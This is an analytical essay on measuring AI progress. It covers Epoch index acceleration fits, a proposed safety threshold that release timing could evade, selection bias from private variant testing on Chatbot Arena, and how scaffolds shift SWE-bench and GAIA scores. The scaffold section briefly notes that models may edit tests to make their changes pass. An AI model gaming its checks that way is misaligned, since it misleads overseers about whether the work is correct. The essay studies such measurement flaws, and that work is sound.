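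In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 each with the previous major version because it wanted to capture how people perceive progress. A buyer deciding whether to switch from o3-pro to GPT-5 would need a direct comparison of those two models.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern. Epoch AI gave it a score of 167 after its release on 3 September 2026. That is 17 points above GPT-5, about 6 above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July, and 2 above the record that Claude Fable 5.1 had set two days before. The score is also close to the earlier trend. Epoch AI's line through the records up to June 2026 reaches 165.3 on Astra's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was therefore a big improvement on GPT-5 mainly because more than a year of normal progress had passed.

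The largest gains in the table came from models with no GPT number. Together, o1-mini and o1 raised the record by 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, more than half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", the gain for that generation would have been 16 points in 21 months, and the model now called GPT-5 would have looked like a 7-point update.

Models with the same version number can also differ in ability. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. OpenAI released all three within two weeks, yet the 18-point gap between the best and worst is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

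A higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it scores 12 points higher. The data behind that analysis put GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The central estimate is about three times the estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, a multiple about twenty times larger. By the same estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scores 3 points lower.

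### Dating the acceleration

Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 averaged 10 points a year, but it was uneven. The record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 22.4 points in the next 16 months. A chart of only GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 can't show this because its line can bend only at GPT-5, so the acceleration would appear to start with that model's release in August 2025.

Epoch AI used all the records instead, and extended the data back to December 2021, which gave 17 points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date k:

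y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

The slope is b before date k and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 values of k and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. The best date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.85, an 85% acceleration that Epoch's summary rounds up to 90%. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The date from the three-point chart is a year outside the date interval.

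The earlier slope is 8.3 points a year because Epoch's data include the rise to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 7 points higher a year later. A trend that starts at GPT-4 leaves out that jump, so its early slope is only 1.3 points a year and the later acceleration looks thirteenfold.

One of the 17 records depends on how Epoch counted versions. The edition behind the 90% figure lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3, which was a record for that date. The September 2026 edition splits the entry into a May 2024 version that scored 127.2 and a September 2024 version that scored 132.7, and neither set an overall record. The older edition therefore seems to combine a September score with a May date.

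A fit to the 17 records in the older table reproduces Epoch's slopes. Without the merged entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken the place of Gemini 1.5 Pro in those records. Making that change moves the best-fit date to about the middle of May 2024 and raises the ratio from 1.85 to about 2.0, which slightly strengthens Epoch's conclusion.

Neither April nor May matches the release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The fitting method may explain the gap. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model and found gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other. Progress seems to have jumped and then continued at a faster rate. A fit whose two lines have to meet can't show a jump, so it starts the steeper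 line early to reach the same height. The separate lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. The April date is better read as a result of the fitting method than as the month when progress sped up.

Epoch tested the evidence for an acceleration by resampling its records 2,000 times. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had already found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

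Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, but warns that a year of earlier data is too little to detect a break reliably.

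*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection by comparing the ECI's scale to that of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Saying that progress rose from 8 to 15 points a year assumes that a point means the same at 120 as at 150. In one sense it does, because under the ECI's formula each point changes the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. But the benchmarks themselves may not be comparable over time. The post argues that developers and testers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared measurement flaw could make both the ECI and METR's time horizons show an acceleration in 2024. The two are also no longer separate sources, since Epoch now includes METR's time horizons among the ECI's inputs.

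I think the acceleration is more likely real than not, mostly because the gains from o1-mini and o1 were large. I am much less confident in the exact ratio, and very little evidence supports a forecast that depends on it being 1.85 rather than 1.3.

### A safety threshold based on the previous model

Some proposals would attach consequences to a measured acceleration. AI companies have published thresholds for automating AI research that are meant to trigger extra precautions, but the thresholds differ and outsiders can't easily check them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold based on the observed rate of progress. An auditor would measure AI progress to establish a baseline trend, then compare a company's latest frontier model with its immediate predecessor to determine whether the new model breaks that trend.

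This uses public results, so an auditor wouldn't need to know how much of the research a company had automated. But the gain over a predecessor equals the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases, and the company controls when it releases. Suppose a company normally improves by 14 points a year and releases a model every six months, so a typical gain is 7 points. If its pace doubles, the next gain is 14 points and crosses the threshold. If the company also starts releasing every three months, the gain stays at 7 points and looks normal. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid the threshold, because faster progress is a good reason to release more often.

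Dividing each gain by the time since the last release removes this problem but creates another. OpenAI's record-setting models after GPT-5 show how unstable the result is:

| New model | Compared with | Days between | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 | 61 | 0.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 65 | 4.8 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | 1.2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | 2.3 | 30 |
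| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 24 |

OpenAI gained 11.7 points over the whole 259-day period, or 16.5 points a year, which is close to the general trend of 14. But an alarm set at twice that trend, 28 points a year, would have gone off at GPT-5.4 Pro.

Measurement error alone could produce swings of this size. The 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro extends about 2.6 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6. If two such scores have independent errors, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 1.6, or about 2.2 points. Over a 28-day gap, an error of that size changes the annualized rate by nearly 30 points a year. The actual error is probably smaller, because closely related models are scored on many of the same benchmarks and some of the errors cancel, but even an error a third as large would make a single comparison unreliable.

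The auditor also has to decide which model is the predecessor. The table compares GPT-5.2 Pro with GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's previous record-holder. By version number, GPT-5.2 should be compared with GPT-5.1, which came out 28 days earlier and scored slightly below GPT-5. That gives a gain of 3.7 points, or 48 points a year. Unreleased models make the choice harder, since GPT-6.2 Astra could be compared with either GPT-6 Astra or the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

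A comparison with the company's best model from at least a year earlier would be much harder to distort through frequent releases. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5 comes close to this, and gives 16 points a year. But this method is slow to show a change of pace. If a company's pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year three months ago, its gain over the past year would be only 17.5 points, well within the range of ordinary variation. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a fitted break could detect a doubling within two to three months under moderate noise. However, the same method often detected accelerations that weren't there, so an auditor who wants a warning that early will have to investigate many false alarms.

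## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: many variants tested, one published

A company gets more chances to set a record if it releases models frequently. It can gain the same advantage by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score. This practice became controversial in April 2025, after Meta advertised a high score on the website Chatbot Arena for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to a version that Meta did not release.

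### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, started in 2023 as a project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

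A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and the site can rank two models that never met by using the opponents they share. The published score is 400 · log10(π) plus a constant, where π is the model's strength, on the same scale as chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their battles, and a model 10 points ahead should win just over 51%.

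### Second place and 32nd place

Meta's launch announcement, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version". That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Testers then noticed that the downloadable model was different. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had described the tested version as optimized for conversation. LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April (The Decoder, 2025).

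Meta defended itself by saying that it regularly experiments with different variants and had now released the open version for developers to customise, according to AI Chief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark*. The announcement did include the word "experimental", but Meta used the score to support a claim about Maverick's value, and a reader would naturally assume this meant the Maverick it had released.

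In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to update its own policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that Llama 4's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

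### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

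The researchers counted private tests by collecting a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and working out which companies the anonymous models belonged to. They found 27 models from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could test all of its variants, keep the scores private and publish only the one it preferred.

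"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports two tests of submitting more than one entry to Chatbot Arena. The same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, submitted under two names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals for the identical checkpoints overlap. Overlap alone is a crude test, and a better test uses the intervals' width. They extend about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference. A gap of 17 points or more would therefore arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Both sides accept that the experiment shows ordinary noise, but they still disagree about how much a company can gain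 from that noise.

The same calculation for the 32B variants gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference between them was probably real. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they obtained, and the evidence is weaker if they picked the pair from a larger set.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025. But LMArena also promised to say explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. LMArena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That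 is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which held second place without being available to the public.

Testing more variants also gives a company more data, because visitors send prompts to each one. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena did not deny the imbalance and said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

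LMArena and the paper disagreed about open models' share of the data, mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena said the share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% the paper reported. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that Singh and colleagues attribute to models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### How much luck adds to the best score

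Suppose that a company tests k equally good variants, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The company publishes the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the true value by

s · ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The integral is 0.56 for two variants and 2.0 for 27, so the best of Meta's 27 would have scored about 2.0s too high if all of them had been equally good.

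The size of s depends on the number of votes. After n battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.5/√n. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 points of score, so s is roughly 347/√n. This gives the following average gains from luck alone:

| Variants tested | Multiple of s | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
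|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula gives 14, and accounting for ties would lower that slightly, so the two agree well.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their own simulation, but their paper gives two sizes, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores are spread. The table's multiples support this, since a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Both are implausibly large for measurement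 error on a site that collects thousands of votes per model, so 100 points is not a credible estimate of what luck can add.

The true gain could still be larger than LMArena's figure, because a standard error based on the number of votes leaves out other sources of variation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites work by Solomon Messing that also counts the choice of judges, the wording of prompts and the randomness of the models' answers. Messing estimates that 27 variants allow a gain of 56 points, which a better testing procedure could reduce to 32.

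The table also assumes that the variants' errors are independent. On a fixed set of questions they usually aren't, because closely related models tend to get the same questions wrong. Testing near-copies therefore gives a company fewer chances at a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. On Chatbot Arena, however, each variant faces its own visitors and opponents, and Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same company, so the full correction for 27 tries is about right.

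### What fresh votes can and can't fix

A lucky score doesn't stay lucky. Once the company has chosen its winner, new votes are no more likely to favour it than its true ability warrants. If the site throws away the old votes and uses only new ones, the average error from selection disappears at once. If it keeps the old votes, the error shrinks in proportion to their share of the total:

remaining error = original error × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

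With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the original error is about 13 points. It falls to about 6 points after another 3,000 votes and to just over 1 point after 27,000. LMArena is therefore right that continued testing removes this error. But a company advertises its score at launch, when there are few or no fresh votes, and that score may stay in news stories and charts long after new votes have corrected the leaderboard.

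Luck is also far too small to explain the gap between the two Mavericks. In Cohere's experiment, the leaderboard had about one model for every 4 points of score. At that spacing, 13 points gained by luck would move a model up about three places, while the 30 places between the two Mavericks correspond to more than 100 points. Most of that gap must come from a real difference between the models. Visitors preferred the chat version's answers, and more votes would not have brought its score down to the released model's.

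When variants differ in true score, part of the winner's advantage is real and part is luck. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score should exceed the average true score by m · √(τ² + s²), where m is the multiple in the table. The real share of this advantage is τ²/(τ² + s²). With 27 variants, 1,000 votes each and a τ of 20 points, the winner scores about 46 points above the average variant. With fresh votes, this lead would shrink by about 11 points, to about 35.

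LMArena considers the real part of the gain a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the winner, which Meta did not do, and if voters' preferences match what the developer's users need. The second condition can also fail, because a developer can improve a model's answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask without making it more capable in general.

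Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small Cohere model on three mixtures of data. They then compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site:

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Training on arena data can therefore produce a large improvement on arena questions that doesn't carry over to a broader test. A company choosing among 27 variants by arena scores could favour the same kind of narrow improvement. LMArena pointed out that another language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many votes a company would gain from real visitors.

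### Arena's rules in late 2026

Under the rules in force in late October 2026, the experimental Maverick could not have stayed on the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the ranking to models that the public can download, use through a public service or access through an API. A company may publish a score before release if it offers the model on the site and publicly commits to a full release within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

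Companies may still test several variants anonymously and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, perhaps three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena adopted neither proposal. It also lets a company withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but it won't stop a test of a public one.

Arena's main protection against lucky scores is a temporary label. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, which marks the score of any model the site tested anonymously before release as "preliminary". But the policy now requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove the label, so outsiders can't tell how much selection error remains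 at that point.

In July 2026, Arena went further with Claude Fable 5 and recalculated its scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Doing the same for every privately tested model would remove the selection error completely, but confidence intervals would be wider in the first weeks.

The site also lists the same model separately for different configurations and scaffolds. GPT-5.4 appeared on its coding leaderboard at high and medium reasoning effort in OpenAI's scaffold, and Claude Opus 5 has separate "high" and "max" entries. Readers can see more precisely what they are comparing, but a model tested in many setups also gets more chances to take first place.

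### Luck in a series of records

A record series has the same bias even if nobody hides any results, because a record is by definition the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that 27 equally good models come out one after another, each with an independent error. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of new records after the first model is

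1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27 ≈ 2.9

A chart of these models would show about three advances, although there was no progress at all.

Recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the highest-scoring of five equally good models would on average score up to 1.9 points too high. That is close to the median gain of 2.0 points from one record to the next, so some of the smaller records could easily be luck.

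Luck has much less effect on the long-term trend. Like a better scaffold, it changes the slope only if its effect grows over time. If the number of models competing for the record rises from 5 to 50 over two years, the bias rises from 1.16s to 2.25s, which adds less than one point a year to the index's trend of about 14 points a year. Testing more settings has a similar effect. If a tester reports the best of six reasoning efforts for each new model but only one result for each old model, luck alone favours the new models by up to 1.3s, in addition to any real benefit from the extra settings.

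Which model leads is much less certain than the trend. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored models on fixed questions. The higher-ranked model had a statistically significant lead in only three pairs, even before any correction for private tests. For cases where the number of variants a company tried is unknown, they also devised a way to calculate how many it could have tried before its lead stopped being significant. In the simplest version of this calculation, the top model's lead on that leaderboard stays significant with 17 hidden variants if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27, the number Meta tested.

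## SWE-bench Verified: the same model in new agent software

Besides testing many variants, developers can raise a score by putting the same weights into a better scaffold. The effect is clear on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, because many organisations have run the same models on it in different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold has moved some models' scores by less than a point and others' by about 15 points. But when METR tried two well-known commercial scaffolds on its own tasks, it found no measurable benefit.

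### What the scaffold does in the test

The test consists of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from a larger set, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. Each task is a real bug report or request from the code-sharing site GitHub, together with the project's code as it was before a programmer dealt with it. The reviewers judged that 196 of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes to fix and 45 more than an hour. The model changes the code, and the task counts as solved only if the code then passes all of the task's unit tests, which are small automatic checks that parts of the code behave correctly.

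Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the scaffold's work in this test as a simple loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and tells it which tools and how many tokens it has.
2. The model reasons and asks for one action, such as searching the code or editing a file.
3. The scaffold carries out the action in an isolated copy of the project and returns the output, with a reminder of the remaining tokens.
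4. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of tokens.

Small details of this loop can determine whether a correct repair counts. Epoch instructs the model not to modify the tests, because it might otherwise rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests used for scoring. The scaffold also deletes the project's later history, where the model could otherwise look up the human programmer's solution.

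SWE-bench Verified has always measured a model together with its scaffold, the agent software it runs in. When OpenAI launched the test, it reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o in Agentless, the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried. Epoch AI concluded in a review of the test that the score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's abilities.

### Epoch's upgrade of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Epoch replaced its scaffold, rebuilt the environments the tasks run in, and changed the token limits. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. A day later it added results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their models.

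Epoch's changelog doesn't list old and new scores together, so it doesn't show how much each model gained. Even a full list wouldn't show the effect of the scaffold alone, because Epoch changed three things at once. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% on Epoch's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had published. Those scores come from two different testers, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between Epoch's old and new methods.

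The testers also use slightly different tasks. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477. The difference in tasks probably explains very little of the 8-point gap. When Epoch applied its own exclusions to GPT-5 Mini's results on another leaderboard, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

An upgrade like this can distort a trend if one chart combines old and new results. In the earlier example of a switch halfway through two years, a new scaffold that adds 10 points to every score would make the fitted line rise 7.5 points a year too fast. Epoch avoids this by showing only results from the new version in its default chart, so older models disappear from it unless Epoch has tested them again.

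### One model, several scores

In an earlier newsletter article on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch considered the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test.

Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists scores from February 2026 for the same models in three open-source scaffolds on its page *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model issue one command at a time and gives it no special editing tools.

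| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 0.7 |

With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the small differences could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop of 7.6 points is harder to dismiss as noise because it is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, even if we treat the two runs as independent.

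The measured gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier, also varies by scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 2.2 points higher in SWE-agent, 4.4 in OpenHands and 9.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Each comparison is fair in the usual sense, because both models use the same scaffold, but the largest gap is more than four times the smallest.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is an early case of a developer publishing two scores for one model. Anthropic reported 62.3% with a simple scaffold and about 70% with a custom one. The custom scaffold made several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This took much more computation, so a customer who ran the model once per task should not have expected to get the higher score.

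The apparent gain of 8 points is slightly too large. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's results, gives 63.7% for the model without the custom scaffold. Epoch notes that Anthropic used only 489 tasks for this model. The 63.7% and 62.3% scores are therefore the same result with different denominators, since 63.7% of 489 and 62.3% of 500 both come to the same number of solved tasks. On the same 489 tasks, the custom scaffold added between 6 and 7 points.

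Three months later, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Its predecessor had scored 9 points lower in the simple scaffold, but less than 3 points lower in the custom one. A customer willing to pay for many attempts could already have gotten about 70% of the 9-point improvement from the old weights. The new model still mattered because it reached the higher score without the extra attempts.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a much larger gap, of about 29 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures come from a study by Pimpale and colleagues, which gives the model 33% with little tuning and 62.2% with a lot. But Anthropic released two models under that name, in June and October, and reported 33.4% for the first and 49.0% for the second. If the study's 33% comes from the June model and its 62.2% from the October model, part of the gap is due to the model update.

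Models also often do better in scaffolds built by the companies that made them than in minimal ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on other kinds of software work, found notable improvements when OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in Codex and Claude Code instead of mini-SWE-agent. In the companies' scaffolds, the models searched, explored and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, likewise found that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex than in a command-line-only scaffold.

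### Starace's experiment

Comparisons collected from leaderboards usually differ in more than the scaffold. Starace tried to hold the rest fixed, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, in three scaffolds:

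- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles: one plans, one acts and one reviews the progress.
- Planner-then-Executor, in which the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

The best-known result is a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, between 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. Its size depends on how one treats a technical fault. For some attempts, Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, and those attempts ended without an answer. Starace analysed the data with these attempts counted as failures and again with them left out:

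| Level 2 gap between best and worst scaffold | Faulty attempts fail | Faulty attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The fault accounts for almost the whole difference between the two figures for Opus. Planner-Actor-Rater completed 82% of its Level 2 attempts with this model. If 84% of those were right, then 69% of all attempts were, which is 13 points above ReAct. The lower figure counts every lost attempt as a failure, which is too harsh. The higher figure is accurate only if the lost attempts would have done as well as the others, so it may be too generous if the fault tended to hit questions that needed more web research. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

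ReAct also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model had to steer from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus performs almost equally well with those two scaffolds, and much better with either than with ReAct. That gap could therefore come from the tools as much as from how the scaffold organises the work.

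Comparing only the two scaffolds with identical tools removes this problem. Gemini, which the fault did not affect, scored 86.0% at Level 2 in Planner-then-Executor and 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater. The 95% intervals for these scores overlap, so the 10.8-point difference is uncertain. Haiku provides firmer evidence, because its Level 1 score in Planner-then-Executor was 22.6%, clearly below its scores in both other scaffolds.

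Starace had expected better models to depend less on their scaffolds, which fits Epoch's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. With the faulty attempts left out, this was true at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. This may be because a strong model already answers most easy questions but still has room to improve on hard ones.

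Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the plan had been to use it. This limits how far the results carry over, because a scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans at length. The gap is also the highest score minus the lowest, which can never be negative, so a confidence interval just above zero, like the one for GPT-5.5, is not evidence of a real effect.

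A smaller experiment shows how easily noise can produce such gaps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across the scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks. Noise from a single run was about 13 points, so the paper treats its result as a rough estimate.

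### What explains more, the model or the scaffold?

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed a much larger set of results, covering 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard runs models on tests of coding, science, web use and customer service, and records both accuracy and cost. On most of these tests, it compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that test.

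The researchers predicted accuracy from the test and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

The analysis compares results at equal cost, so it doesn't show that scaffolds contribute more to ability than models do. Better models usually cost more per token, and the cost term therefore absorbs some of their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues rightly describe their result as one about price and performance together. Most scaffolds in the data also appear on only one test, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a scaffold from that of its test.

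The largest effect they report is also on cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, switching to a specialised scaffold sometimes made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They compare this to two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold a year. This is the most favourable case, and on GAIA the switch made some models perform worse.

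A scaffold built for a test can also contain some of the test's answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the data, excluded one τ-bench scaffold because of leaked data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* explains that the scaffold's worked examples overlapped with the test's tasks. Such a scaffold raises test scores without helping real customers.

Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether scaffolds have improved over time. This is the most important unknown for a trend line, because a scaffold effect distorts the slope only if it grows or spreads.

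### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

The best evidence on change over time comes from a single product. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold from Alibaba. They kept the model fixed by running Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 attempts.

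The share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% across releases and averaged 30.5%, with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the best score. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. One release solved the same share of tasks as its predecessor from the day before but used 52% more tokens. The software had passed all of its developers' automatic checks, which don't measure the agent's performance or token use.

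Some of the variation between releases is luck. Two attempts by the same release at the same task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. That implies a standard error for each release of

√(0.123 / 2 / 100) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

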